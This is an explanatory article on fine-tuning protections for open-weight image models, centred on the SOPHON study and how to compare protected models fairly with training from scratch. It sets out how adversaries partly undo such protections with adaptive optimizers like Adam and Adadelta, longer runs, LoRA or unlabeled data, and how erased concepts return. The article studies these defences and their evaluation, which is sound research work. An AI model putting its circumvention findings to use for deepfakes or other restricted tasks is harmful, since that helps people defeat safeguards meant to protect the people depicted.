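# Testing whether protected image models resist fine-tuning to restricted tasks: how to compare them fairly with training from scratch

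## What is a fine-tuning protection, and why compare it with training from scratch?

A fine-tuning protection is a change that a developer makes to a neural network's weights before publishing them, to make it hard for others to retrain the network for a use the developer wants to block, called a restricted task. The weights are the numbers that determine the network's output for any input. For image models, restricted tasks include copying a named artist's style, making sexual images of real people, and guessing a trait such as sexual orientation from a photograph. The original task is whatever the developer first trained the network to do, and a good protection does not make the network worse at it.

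Researchers have worked on such protections since 2022, and since 2023 they have called them immunization in many papers. The strongest claim anyone makes for such a protection is that adapting the protected model to the restricted task takes as many resources as training a new model from scratch. Testing this claim requires doing both and comparing them, and the result can depend on how the experimenter sets them up.

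### Pre-training, fine-tuning and LoRA

Training from scratch starts with random weights. The network processes a batch of examples, a loss function turns its errors into a single number, and an optimizer (the rule for updating weights) adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that number. Each round is called a step. A small classifier may need thousands of steps, while a large image generator needs far more steps and a very large set of images.

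Most developers start from a network that someone else has trained instead of training one from scratch. A company or laboratory publishes a network pre-trained on a large, general dataset. Another developer then fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for a new task. *SOPHON* (Deng, Pang et al., 2024) explains that a few samples and a little training are enough because the network has already learned things that carry over to the new task. The pre-training advantage is how much better or faster such a network learns the new task than a network with random weights. A fine-tuning protection is meant to remove that advantage for the restricted task and keep it for all others.

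Someone fine-tuning a model can update every weight or only some layers, keep the last layer or replace it with a randomly initialized one, and choose hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate (how far the weights move at each step). The lightest option for a classifier is a linear probe, a new final layer trained while the rest of the network stays fixed.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a popular way to fine-tune image generators with little compute. For an $n \times d$ weight matrix $W$, LoRA keeps $W$ fixed and trains a product $AB$ that is added to it, where $A$ is $n \times r$ and $B$ is $r \times d$. If $n$ and $d$ are both 1,000 and $r$ is 4, the user trains 8,000 numbers instead of a million. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) report in *Deepfakes on Demand* that a typical LoRA job needs as few as 20 images, 24 gigabytes of graphics memory and around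 15 minutes.

### What the two kinds of image model do

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. Its prediction is the class with the highest probability. Training usually minimizes cross-entropy, a loss that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Results are easier to read as accuracy, the share of test pictures that the network labels correctly.

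A diffusion model generates pictures, and it learns to do so by removing noise. In training, a program takes a real image $x_0$, draws random noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, and mixes the two:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $t$ sets how far the image has dissolved. At small $t$ the picture is almost clean, because $\bar\alpha_t$ is close to 1, and at the largest $t$ hardly anything but noise remains. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$, and in a text-to-image model also an encoded prompt $c$, and has to predict the noise that went in. The denoising loss is its average squared error:

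$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) - \epsilon \rVert^2$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$. To generate a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and has the network strip it away bit by bit.

The noise has variance 1, so a network that always predicted zero would have a denoising loss of about 1 per pixel value, and a working model's loss is well below that. A low loss on an artist's paintings means the network predicts noise well on pictures of that sort, but it doesn't measure whether a viewer would recognize the artist in the finished image.

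### Why the weights need protecting

With a closed model, users send requests to the developer's servers, and the developer can refuse them, log them or cut off a user's access. With an open model, anyone can download the weights and run them on their own machine, where the developer can't control how they are used. The safeguards that developers traditionally ship with open models are easy to bypass. Stable Diffusion, the best-known family of open image generators, came with a filter that replaces offensive pictures with a blank one, but *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) points out that users can remove such a filter by deleting a few lines of code. Users can also ignore licenses that forbid harmful use, as *IMMA* (Zheng and Yeh, 2023) observes.

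Concept erasure is a more serious attempt. The developer trains the generator a little further until it stops producing, say, Van Gogh's style on request. This does change the weights, but it targets only the model's behavior as released. In *GIFT*, Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a generator from which Van Gogh's style had supposedly been erased, and the style was back by step 100. They concluded that an adversary could adapt the erased model about as easily as the ordinary one.

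People often retrain open image models for harmful purposes. Hawkins and colleagues counted almost 35,000 publicly downloadable model variants made to depict identifiable people, which had been downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of the roughly 2,000 variants they examined more closely, 96% targeted women. Most variants were LoRA adapters.

In their threat model (the set of assumptions about who can do what), Deng and colleagues assume that the adversary has the released weights, samples for the restricted task and a free choice of fine-tuning strategy. The adversary may also know that the model is protected. The developer can change the weights in any way before release, but not afterwards. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that this puts the developer at a disadvantage, because they must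 prepare for fine-tuning data and settings that only the adversary will choose.

The developer must also know in advance what to block. Henderson and colleagues assume a known, defined harmful use for which the developer has data. This assumption works well enough for a famous painter but much less well for deepfakes. The people depicted in the variants that Hawkins and colleagues found include Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers, and no developer could gather pictures of everyone like them.

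### The general idea of a protection

Most protections are built by simulating the attack. Before release, the developer briefly fine-tunes the model on the restricted task, as an adversary would, and measures how well that worked. The developer then changes the starting weights so that the same fine-tuning would have worked less well, and repeats the cycle many times. In Zheng and Yeh's version, an inner loop lowers the loss on the unwanted concept, and an outer loop changes the released weights so that this loss ends up as high as possible. The outer loop could do this by ruining the network, so many methods add a safeguard, such as continued training on the original task or on harmless pictures. If this works, the released weights still perform the original task but are a bad starting point for the restricted one. The simulated attack has to be short to save computation, so Zheng and Yeh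 approximate the adversary's whole fine-tuning run with a single step at a time. Only a test can show whether the protection survives a longer or different run.

### The three runs

In a full test, the experimenter uses the same restricted data to fine-tune the protected model, fine-tune the unprotected model (the same pre-trained network before the developer altered it), and train a network of the same design from random weights.

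An invented example shows why all three matter. Suppose the restricted task is classification and each run gets the same number of steps. The unprotected model reaches 90% accuracy, the protected model 62% and the network trained from scratch 60%. The protection has removed 28 points out of the 30-point advantage that pre-training gave the unprotected model over training from scratch. An adversary still gains 2 points by downloading the protected model. In this case the developer could fairly say that adapting the model is about as hard as starting over.

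Suppose the two reference runs still reach 90% and 60%, but the protected model reaches 75%. The protection has removed only half of the advantage that fine-tuning has over training from scratch. Deng and colleagues call an outcome between the two reference runs a partial success for the adversary.

In another case, the unprotected model reaches 90%, the scratch run 88% and the protected model 87%. A paper could truthfully report that the protected model again did about as well as one trained from scratch, but the result is nearly worthless because pre-training hardly helped with this task. Henderson and colleagues ran into this problem when their restricted task was to identify a person's gender from a written biography. A randomly initialized network got past 90% accuracy with only ten examples, so they replaced the pronouns with "they" and "their", which made the task hard enough for pre-training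 to matter.

Plenty of studies leave out the scratch run. The score that Zheng and Yeh introduced, the similarity gap ratio, uses only the other two. It takes the similarity between generated images and reference images of the unwanted concept, and computes how far that similarity falls when the developer has protected the model:

$$\text{SGR} = \frac{S_{\text{unprotected}} - S_{\text{protected}}}{S_{\text{unprotected}}}$$

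When Li and colleagues reran Zheng and Yeh's method on Van Gogh's style under its original settings, they measured a ratio of about 18%, so the protection had some effect. But a protected model with an 18% drop could still be far better than anything an adversary could train from random weights, and the ratio doesn't show whether it is.

*Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a comparison with no pre-training. Its definition, worked out for linear models, requires that a linear probe for the harmful task be harder to train on the protected network's features than on the raw input, which is what an adversary would have without a pre-trained network. A linear probe on raw input is still a weaker baseline than a full network trained from scratch, which can learn its own features.

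### Why training from scratch became the yardstick

The idea dates from the first paper in the field, which Henderson and colleagues first posted in 2022. They aimed to make harmful fine-tuning require so much data or computation that an adversary "would rather start from scratch" than use the released model.

Training from scratch is the right comparison because an adversary doesn't have to use the protected weights. They can fill the same network with random numbers and train it on the restricted data, and no change to the released file will slow them down. An adversary will therefore choose whichever takes less effort, adapting the protected model or training from scratch. A protection can make adaptation harder, but once adaptation takes more effort than training from scratch, making it harder still achieves nothing, so the most a protection can do is cancel the advantage of pre-training.

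Taken literally, a claim that fine-tuning a protected model is even harder than training from scratch therefore describes an adversary who persists with a bad starting point when a better one is available. Deng and colleagues accept this and treat training from scratch as the adversary's worst case. Henderson and colleagues note that an adversary could also reset part of the network and keep the rest, losing some of the value of pre-training but removing some of the obstruction. To make fine-tuning as hard as training from scratch, a protection would have to leave no part of the network worth keeping.

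Because a protection is measured against training from scratch, its practical value depends on how hard that training is for the task. A protection that makes fine-tuning as hard as training from scratch is a formidable barrier if the model is a text-to-image generator that needed a vast dataset and a large computing budget, but it delays someone by only a night if the model is a small classifier that a student could train overnight.

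*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) considers only adversaries without the budget to train from scratch. These adversaries would not train from scratch themselves, but the scratch run still measures how much of the pre-training advantage is left. A real adversary might also download a different, unprotected model.

### From task blocking to the findings of 2026

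The field started with text in 2022, when Henderson and colleagues proposed task blocking and tested it on a very small language model. The protected model learned the blocked gender task about as poorly as a randomly initialized one. In 2023, Zheng and Yeh extended the approach to text-to-image models with IMMA and called it "immunizing" them. In 2024, Deng and colleagues introduced SOPHON and reported that fine-tuning protected classifiers and diffusion models took about as much effort as training from scratch, or more. In 2025, Zheng and colleagues proposed a more mathematical method that works on the condition number, the ratio between the largest and smallest curvature of the loss. When that ratio is large, the standard guarantee of fast training weakens.

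In February 2026 Rosati and colleagues proved that a sufficiently informed adversary can undo a broad class of protections that work by slowing training down, with an overhead that grows only linearly with the size of the model. In June Sarker, Ibn Abdul Hakim and colleagues, in *Immunizing Models Against Harmful Long-Horizon Fine-Tuning via Contractive Optimization Dynamics*, presented CLAMP, a method designed to resist thousands of fine-tuning steps, whereas earlier methods had simulated only a few. In November Nguyen, Le and colleagues, in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, argued that a large condition number is necessary for slow fine-tuning but does not guarantee it. The same month Li and colleagues tested four protections, including IMMA and CLAMP, and found that all weakened substantially when the real fine-tuning differed from the simulated kind. In many cases the protected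 model relearned the restricted task nearly as well as the unprotected one.

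## What did the SOPHON study test, and what did it find?

Deng and colleagues tested SOPHON on five classifiers and one diffusion model. Based on these experiments, they claim that fine-tuning a protected model incurs an overhead "comparable to or even greater than training from scratch."

SOPHON builds on non-transferable learning, which trains a classifier to do well on one kind of picture and badly on another. Such a classifier fails at the restricted task when the developer releases it, but an adversary with labeled examples can soon fix this by fine-tuning it. Deng and colleagues wanted the network to keep failing at the restricted task after fine-tuning. They also wanted it to keep its performance on the original task, which they call intactness.

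### The objective

The method combines these aims in one quantity, which the developer minimizes by changing the weights $\theta$:

$$\min_\theta\; -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_A,\;\phi\sim\Phi}\; L\big(\phi(f_\theta)(x)\big)\;+\;\mu\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_S}\; L\big(f_\theta(x)\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network, $D_A$ is the restricted data, and $D_S$ is the data for the original task. $\Phi$ is the set of fine-tuning runs an adversary might choose from, $\phi$ is one whole run, and $\phi(f_\theta)$ is the resulting network. Because of the minus sign, minimizing the first term maximizes the adversary's final loss. The second term keeps the loss on the original task low, and $\mu$ sets its weight.

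Deng and colleagues started from a stricter version, in which the loss on the original task could rise by no more than a fixed amount. They found it too hard to solve and used the weighted sum instead. The weighted sum doesn't limit how much that loss can rise, so the developer has to measure afterwards how much the protection has reduced accuracy on the original task.

The first term is also difficult because $\phi(f_\theta)$ has no formula. The only way to find out how well a network performs after fine-tuning is to fine-tune it.

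### Two alternating loops

SOPHON therefore simulates the adversary over and over, and alternates these simulations with ordinary training. One round goes like this:

1. The program copies the current weights and picks fine-tuning settings at random: a learning rate between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-2}$, a batch size between 50 and 250, and either the existing last layer or a new random one.
2. It fine-tunes the copy on restricted data for 50 steps. After every step it measures the copy's performance on separate restricted data.
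3. It adds up these 50 measurements and changes the original weights in the direction that makes the copy do worse.
4. It takes one step of ordinary training on the original task, to repair any damage.

The default is 800 rounds. In each round, Deng and colleagues ran one simulated attack on each of three graphics processors, for a total of 2,400 attacks and 120,000 simulated steps. The sum in step 3 covers the whole attack, so a network that learns nothing for 40 steps and then recovers still counts against the protection. The simulated adversary always updates every weight and uses Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. They chose it to represent a strong opponent.

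Step 3 involves a hard calculation. Suppose the simulated attack had only one step, with learning rate $\eta$. The copy's weights would then be $\theta' = \theta - \eta\nabla L(\theta)$. By the chain rule, the effect of the original weights on the copy's test loss $L_\alpha$ is

$$\nabla_\theta L_\alpha(\theta') = \big(I - \eta\,\nabla^2 L(\theta)\big)\,\nabla L_\alpha(\theta')$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\nabla^2 L$ contains the second derivatives of the loss. An attack of 50 steps puts 50 such factors in a row, and working through all of them takes a lot of memory and time. SOPHON uses the first-order approximation, which drops the second derivatives. The program computes the gradient at the copy's weights and applies it to the original weights, as if moving one set would move the other by the same amount. This works well while the copy has hardly moved, and less well after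 many steps or at a high learning rate. Deng and colleagues accept that it may make the algorithm less accurate and list a better approximation as future work.

### Why ordinary losses diverge, and what replaces them

Maximizing the loss that the adversary minimizes, the obvious way to make the copy do worse, tends to wreck the training.

Let $p$ be the probability that a classifier gives to the correct class. Cross-entropy is $-\log p$, and its gradient with respect to the correct class's logit (the raw score that the network converts into a probability) is $p - 1$. In ordinary training, $p$ rises towards 1, so the gradient shrinks towards zero and the weights settle. When the loss is maximized instead, $p$ falls towards 0, the gradient's magnitude grows towards 1, and the loss grows without bound, so the weights don't settle. Maximizing a diffusion model's squared error causes the same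 problem, because its gradient grows in proportion to the error. When Deng and colleagues tried maximizing these losses, some runs jumped abruptly and others produced NaN (not-a-number) values.

SOPHON's solution is to minimize a different loss, which is lowest when the network fails at the restricted task. It proposes two such losses for classifiers and one for diffusion models. The simulated adversary still trains its copy of the network with the ordinary loss, and the program uses the replacement losses only to score that copy.

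Inverse cross-entropy is $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives the correct class. It is lowest when $p$ is zero. Its gradient with respect to the correct logit is $p$, so the updates shrink as the network gets worse. At $p = 0.01$, the gradient has a magnitude of 0.01, compared with 0.99 for ordinary cross-entropy.

The other classifier loss measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between a uniform distribution and the network's output. With $C$ classes and predicted probabilities $\hat y_j$ it is

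$$-\frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C}\log\big(C\,\hat y_j\big)$$

It is zero when every class gets a probability of $1/C$, which amounts to guessing. The gradient for each logit is $\hat y_j - 1/C$, so it is also zero at that point.

The inverse cross-entropy loss needs labels and works against one labeled task, while the uniform version needs only pictures and works against any classification of them. Deng and colleagues give the example of a developer who wants to stop a network from inferring race from photographs of faces. Inverse cross-entropy could still allow other uses of the same photographs, such as identifying gender, but the uniform version would suppress them all.

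For diffusion models, SOPHON uses a "denial-of-service loss", $\lVert f(x_t, t)\rVert^2$, which is the squared size of the network's noise prediction. This loss is smallest when the network predicts no noise for any image and therefore removes none. SOPHON reports using the two classifier losses more than 200 times without seeing any instability.

### The experiments

For the main tests, Deng and colleagues trained classifiers on ImageNette, a set of about 13,000 photographs in ten easy classes, and then restricted one of five other datasets. CIFAR-10, CINIC and STL contain small photographs of animals and vehicles, MNIST contains handwritten digits, and SVHN contains digits from house numbers. The researchers trained the diffusion model on CIFAR-100, small photographs of 100 kinds of object, and restricted two sets of faces, CelebA and FFHQ. The classification tasks are harmless stand-ins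 for sensitive ones. The faces are closer to a real concern, since a developer might well want to stop a model from generating fake portraits.

The largest of the five classifiers is CAFormer, which has 53.9 million weights and is used in most of the tests. The others are three sizes of ResNet, a standard family of image networks, and VGG, an older design with 9.6 million weights in the version used here.

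Deng and colleagues compared each protected model with a network trained from scratch and with the unprotected model. In the main classification test, they also fine-tuned a classifier protected by the older non-transferable method. Each run lasted 20 epochs, or passes through the training data. In the main classification test, this came to 5,000 steps, a hundred times as many as in a simulated attack. They repeated each run with five random seeds, which change such things as the order of the data, and reported the average and the spread. Unless they say otherwise, fine-tuning used the Momentum optimizer, which carries part of each step over into the next, with a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ and a batch size of 200.

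They also split each restricted training set in half, using one half to build the protection and the other for the adversary's fine-tuning, because a real adversary would collect their own pictures. This is sensible, but the step counts don't quite match a half-sized set. An epoch of 250 steps with 200 pictures each covers 50,000 pictures, the whole CIFAR-10 training set. Either an "epoch" here means two passes through the adversary's half, or these runs used all the data.

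Deng and colleagues published their code. Its test script can start from protected, unprotected or random weights, so anyone with the datasets can rerun the comparison.

### Results for classifiers

In the main test, the model is a CAFormer trained on ImageNette, and the restricted task is classifying CIFAR-10 images. The figures are percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images. Guessing would give 10%, because CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes.

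| Starting point | Layers trained | 1 epoch | 5 epochs | 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | All | 49.1 | 59.5 | 62.7 |
| Unprotected | All, keeping the last layer | 42.8 | 78.5 | 84.8 |
| Unprotected | All, with a new last layer | 43.1 | 79.1 | 85.1 |
| Unprotected | Only a new last layer | 13.5 | 28.5 | 44.5 |
| Protected | All, keeping the last layer | 10.0 | 10.5 | 15.2 |
| Protected | All, with a new last layer | 10.0 | 10.4 | 13.3 |
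| Protected | Only a new last layer | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.4 |

Pre-training raised accuracy on this task by about 22 points, and under these settings the protection removed all of that gain. After 20 epochs the protected network was still close to chance accuracy, while a network trained from random weights reached 49% after one. The protection also lowered accuracy on ImageNette from 99.6% to 96.2%. The older non-transferable method gave no protection against an adversary who updated all the weights, and those runs ended at 84.4% and 86.7% accuracy.

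When the adversary trains only a new last layer, even the unprotected network reaches only 44.5%, 18 points below the 62.7% achieved by training from scratch. A protected network's scoring below the scratch run in this setting is therefore weak evidence that the protection works, and its 10.4% is better compared with the 44.5%. In the table's other rows, the conclusion depends on the 62.7% figure, and so on how well Deng and colleagues trained the network that started from random weights.

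### Results for the diffusion model

For the diffusion model, Deng and colleagues measured the denoising loss on CelebA faces, where a lower loss is better for the adversary. They tried only one fine-tuning method, which updates the whole network.

| Starting point | Before fine-tuning | 1 epoch | 10 epochs | 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | – | 0.614 | 0.490 | 0.479 |
| Unprotected | 0.477 | 0.457 | 0.447 | 0.445 |
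| Protected | 0.990 | 0.913 | 0.842 | 0.705 |

The protected model starts fine-tuning with almost exactly the loss of a network that always predicts zero, so the denial-of-service loss worked as intended. After 20 epochs, it still performs far worse than the model trained from scratch did after one. Protection raised its loss on the original task only from 0.478 to 0.500.

However, the two reference runs ended with losses only 0.034 apart. The unprotected model, which had not been trained on CelebA, had a loss of 0.477 before any fine-tuning, and training from scratch took 20 epochs to reach about the same loss. The protected model's loss was still falling when the experiment stopped, having dropped by 0.137 over the last ten epochs. The experiment therefore shows that adaptation was much slower for 20 epochs, but not where the loss would have leveled off.

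Deng and colleagues also added noise to real faces and had each model remove it. The unprotected model and the one trained from scratch restored the faces well, but the protected model could hardly restore them at all. Neither this test nor the loss measures whether an adversary could generate a convincing new face. On FFHQ, too, the protected model's loss stayed higher than that of the model trained from scratch.

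### Other datasets, networks and settings

The pattern was similar on the other classification datasets. On CINIC, the scratch run reached 51.3%, the unprotected model 74.4% and the protected model 8.8%. On SVHN, the figures were 84.8%, 93.2% and 19.6%. Across all five datasets, protected models finished between 8.8% and 19.6%. On MNIST, though, the unprotected model beat the scratch run by less than one percentage point.

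On SVHN, the protected model's accuracy was 19.6% at every checkpoint from the first epoch to the last, with no spread between seeds. On MNIST, it also stayed at 11.3% for most of the run. These are the shares of the digit 1 in the two test sets, so the model was almost certainly predicting 1 for every image.

With the other four network designs, protected models ended with between 11.9% and 18.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, though for ResNet-18 the model trained from scratch did as well as the unprotected one. Protection lowered accuracy on the original task by 3.4 to 4.2 points in every design, which is little evidence that larger networks handle it better. Deng and colleagues suggested that they do, with a bigger network better able to serve both aims, because accuracy on the original task was higher in larger protected networks, rising from 91.2% for VGG to 96.2% for CAFormer. But accuracy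 rose nearly as much in the unprotected networks, from 95.4% to 99.6%.

Deng and colleagues then varied the adversary's batch size and learning rate, again with CAFormer and CIFAR-10. The protected model's final accuracy was 10% or less at every setting tested, with batch sizes from 50 to 250 and learning rates from $5\times10^{-6}$ to $10^{-3}$, even though the smallest batch size meant 20,000 steps. These values lie within the range covered by the simulated attacks, which they suggest is why the model resisted. The tests show that the protection holds against the kind of attack simulated, over a much longer run, but they show little about unfamiliar attacks.

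Some of these runs ended at an accuracy of about 1%, far below chance. A network can only be wrong that reliably if it can still distinguish the classes to some extent. Inverse cross-entropy would produce this effect, since it is lowest when the correct class gets no probability. In these runs, the network probably still had the features needed for the restricted task but connected them to the wrong answers.

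The result was different at the highest learning rate, $10^{-2}$, where the protected model averaged 39.2% after 20 epochs and the unprotected model 41.9%, both with standard deviations above 30 points. Deng and colleagues consider this rate too large for fine-tuning, and it clearly suits neither model. But a spread that wide around 39% means some seeds stayed near 10% while others got far higher, and an adversary can run several seeds and keep the best.

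Changing the optimizer made the largest difference. With Momentum and its close relative Nesterov, the protected model stayed at about 10% accuracy. With three optimizers that adapt their step sizes during training, it reached 22.2% (Adagrad), 50.2% (Adam) and 56.4% (Adadelta) after 20 epochs, compared with about 64% for training from scratch. Adam was among the most successful at undoing the protection, even though it was the one optimizer used in SOPHON's simulated attacks. Deng and colleagues take the results as evidence that a protection built against Adam carries over to other optimizers, which is true of Momentum and Nesterov. The headline figures of 10% to 15% come from fine-tuning with Momentum, which is a weaker attack than the one SOPHON simulates.

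### Stated limits and the reviewers' concerns

Deng and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results extend beyond image classification and generation, for example to sound or language, and whether SOPHON works against newer ways of adapting a model, such as LoRA. They report that SOPHON still worked in preliminary experiments that fine-tuned CAFormer with LoRA, but they give no figures. This is a large gap for image generators, because most of the deepfake variants that Hawkins and colleagues counted were LoRA adapters.

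The SOPHON paper was published with a list of two unresolved concerns from its reviewers. In 2024, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy began printing a meta-review with each accepted paper, giving the reviewers' reasons for accepting it and their concerns. The symposium's *CFP Changes for the 2024 Conference* (CFP stands for "call for papers") explains that the organizers hoped reviewers would accept more papers if their criticism was made public. Authors can do more work to have a concern removed.

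Any accuracy above that of the scratch run counts as a partial success for the adversary. This happened in SOPHON's own tests. When Deng and colleagues gave the adaptive optimizers 30 more epochs, the runs with Adam and Adadelta overtook training from scratch, though with many times the effort.

The other concern is that the paper covers only some of the ways to train or adapt a model, so it is unclear how its results would carry over to the rest. Later work has strengthened this concern. Li and colleagues found that four other protections weaken under unfamiliar fine-tuning, but they did not test SOPHON. *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (Hong, Xiang and Liu, 2025) did test it independently, using a VGG network and two datasets, CIFAR and STL, with one as the original task and the other as the restricted one. The adversary could fine-tune for up to 50 epochs on a tenth of the training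 data.

Before the attack, the protected network scored 24.8% on the restricted data. Fine-tuning all its weights raised the score to 72.9%, or to 68.5% with a new last layer, while training only the last layer did not improve it. An ordinary classifier trained only on the original data scored 65.7% on the restricted data. An adversary could also raise the protected network's score to 56.7% using unlabeled restricted pictures.

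These figures are much worse for SOPHON than those in the original paper, but the test was also harder in one respect. CIFAR and STL share nine of their ten classes, so a network that does well on one and badly on the other has to treat photographs of trucks differently depending on which dataset they come from. The protection also did far more damage here: accuracy on the original task was 69.5%, compared with 88.2% after ordinary training. Hong and colleagues chose the method's settings by how the network performed before any attack, so a version tuned to resist fine-tuning might have resisted it better. They didn't train a network from scratch for comparison either, so their test can't show whether the adversary did better by fine-tuning than by starting over. It does show that SOPHON's resistance to fine-tuning depends on the network, the data and the settings.

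## How can the added cost of adapting a protected model be put into a number?

To compare the resources two training runs need, an experimenter can either give both the same amount and compare how well the resulting networks perform, or continue both to the same level of performance and compare the amounts used. Henderson and colleagues defined a measure of each kind when they introduced task blocking.

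### Performance gained and compute saved

The data measure suits an adversary who has few examples. It is the performance the adversary gains by starting from the released weights instead of random ones:

$$\mathcal{E}^{\,n}_{\text{data}}(\theta) = \max_{f\in\mathcal F} M\big(f(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_{f\in\mathcal F} M\big(f(\theta^r, D_n)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the released weights and $\theta^r$ is random weights in the same network. $D_n$ is a set of $n$ examples of the restricted task. Each $f$ is one training setup, with its own learning rate, batch size and number of steps, and $\mathcal F$ is the set of setups the adversary has the resources to try. $M$ is the finished network's score, such as its accuracy. Each term is therefore the score of the adversary's best attempt, with the same number of attempts allowed from both starting points. Henderson and colleagues average the result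 over several values of $n$.

If the difference is zero or negative, the protection has removed the whole pre-training advantage, because the adversary does equally well or better without the released file. Applying the same formula to the unprotected weights gives the size of that advantage.

When examples are plentiful, even a network with random weights may learn the task, and what pre-training saves is mostly computation. The compute measure covers this case:

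$$\mathcal{E}^{\,p}_{\text{compute}}(\theta) = C(\mathcal F,\theta^r,p) - C(\mathcal F,\theta,p)$$

$C$ is the cost of training until some attempt reaches the target level $p$. The random weights come first in the subtraction this time because a lower cost is better for the adversary, so a positive value is again the adversary's gain from the released file. Zero or less means full protection. Henderson and colleagues suggest several units for $C$, including training steps, arithmetic operations, hours and the number of hyperparameter settings tried. They used only the data measure in their experiments and left the compute measure to future work. SOPHON's claim is about overhead, so testing it requires the compute measure.

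Both formulas use the adversary's best attempt, so SOPHON's results change greatly with the adversary's budget, even though the protection stays the same. Deng and colleagues tried five optimizers on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs each. If $\mathcal F$ contains only Momentum, the protected model reaches 10.6% and the network trained from scratch 62.2%, so the data measure is −51.6 points. If $\mathcal F$ contains all five optimizers, the best protected run reaches 56.4% and the best scratch run 64.4%, so the measure rises to −8.0. With 30 more epochs, the best protected run ended at 78.8%, which Deng and colleagues report as 13.4 points above training from scratch.

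### How the target level changes the result

The run that ended at 78.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 used Adadelta. Its learning curve shows how the compute measure works in practice.

| Epoch | Random weights | Unprotected | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5 | 80.1 | 9.8 |
| 5 | 59.7 | 86.6 | 12.3 |
| 10 | 60.8 | 87.1 | 17.6 |
| 15 | 63.6 | 87.3 | 31.4 |
| 20 | 64.4 | 87.3 | 56.4 |
| 50 | – | – | 78.8 |

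Suppose the target is 55%. The scratch run passes it between epochs 1 and 5, and the protected model between epochs 15 and 20. Adapting the protected model therefore takes at least three times as many epochs as training from scratch, and could take up to 20 times as many. Linear interpolation between the checkpoints puts the crossings near epochs 3 and 20, a ratio of about six. By this test, the claim of "comparable or greater" overhead holds by a wide margin.

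The ratio shrinks as the target rises:

| Target accuracy | Epochs from random weights | Epochs from protected weights | Protected ÷ scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | up to 1 | 10–15 | at least 10 |
| 55% | 1–5 | 15–20 | 3–20 |
| 60% | 5–10 | 20–50 | 2–10 |
| 64% | 15–20 | 20–50 | 1–3.3 |
| 75% | more than 20 | 20–50 | less than 2.5 |

Reaching 64% accuracy, close to the scratch run's best, may take hardly any more training with the protected model than from scratch. To reach 75%, an adversary would probably need less training with the protected model, which gets there by epoch 50. The scratch run ended more than ten points short of 75% and had gained less than a point in its last five epochs.

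Deng and colleagues describe the extended runs differently, saying that a persistent adversary gains 10.1 to 13.4 points over training from scratch with ten times the effort, 40 to 50 epochs instead of 3 to 4. But these epoch counts correspond to different accuracies. The 40 to 50 epochs reached 75.6% with Adam or 78.8% with Adadelta, whereas the scratch runs had reached only 62.7% and 59.7% by epoch 5. The table shows that the tenfold figure is right for a low accuracy target, too high for a target of 64%, and meaningless for one that training from scratch never reaches.

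The SOPHON paper calls the protected model's final accuracy "slightly better" than that of training from scratch. The reported gain of 13.4 points implies that training from scratch tops out at about 65.4%, while the unprotected model reached 87.3%. Pre-training was therefore worth about 22 points, and the adversary recovered roughly three fifths of that. SOPHON looks more effective when compared with the unprotected model. Without protection, an adversary passes 75% accuracy within one epoch, so protection multiplied the training needed to reach that target by more than 20.

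Since the target matters so much, an experimenter should choose it before seeing the curves, and preferably report the cost at several levels. The natural choice is the performance at which the network becomes useful for the restricted task. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) builds such a level into its definition of resistance for language models:

$$\max_{t}\; f\big(M^*_{\theta[t]}, D_{\text{harmful}}\big) \le \phi$$

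Here $M^*_{\theta[t]}$ is the protected model after $t$ steps of the adversary's training, $f$ measures how harmful its text is, and $\phi$ is the highest acceptable value of $f$. Harmfulness has to stay at or below $\phi$ at every step. If $f$ measures accuracy instead and $\phi$ is 60%, SOPHON passes when the adversary trains with Adadelta for 20 epochs but fails at 50.

This definition doesn't compare the protected model with a network trained from scratch, so the model could pass because the task is hard for any network, or fail on a task that a network with random weights would learn just as quickly. The paper's condition for benign adaptability does involve step counts, since it requires the protected model to improve on harmless data in about as many steps as the unprotected one.

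### Runs that never reach the target

The scratch run stopped at 64.4% after 20 epochs, so the formula has no exact cost for it at the 75% target. Statisticians call such an observation censored, and the correct entry is "more than 20 epochs". Entering 20 would understate the training required, and entering infinity would claim more than the experiment showed.

Censored runs can still settle the question if both starting points get the same training budget. If the protected model reaches 75% within 50 epochs and a scratch run of 50 epochs doesn't, the protected model has saved the adversary some training, however long the scratch run would have taken to get there. SOPHON's published figures don't support this conclusion because they cover 50 epochs for the protected model but only 20 for the scratch run. The last row of the table therefore gives an upper limit of 2.5 (50 epochs divided by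 20) instead of showing that the protected model is clearly the better starting point.

Averaging over random seeds can hide successes, and may have done so at SOPHON's highest learning rate. With Adagrad, the protected model averaged 49.8% after the extra epochs, with a standard deviation of 32.4 points. Three seeds at about 76% and two stuck at 10% would produce almost exactly these figures. If that is what happened, three of the five attempts reached the target.

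Reporting the share of seeds that reach the target within a given budget is more useful. If each attempt uses a budget of $B$ and succeeds with probability $q$, an adversary who keeps trying needs $B/q$ on average. For $B = 50$ epochs and $q = 3/5$, that is about 83 epochs.

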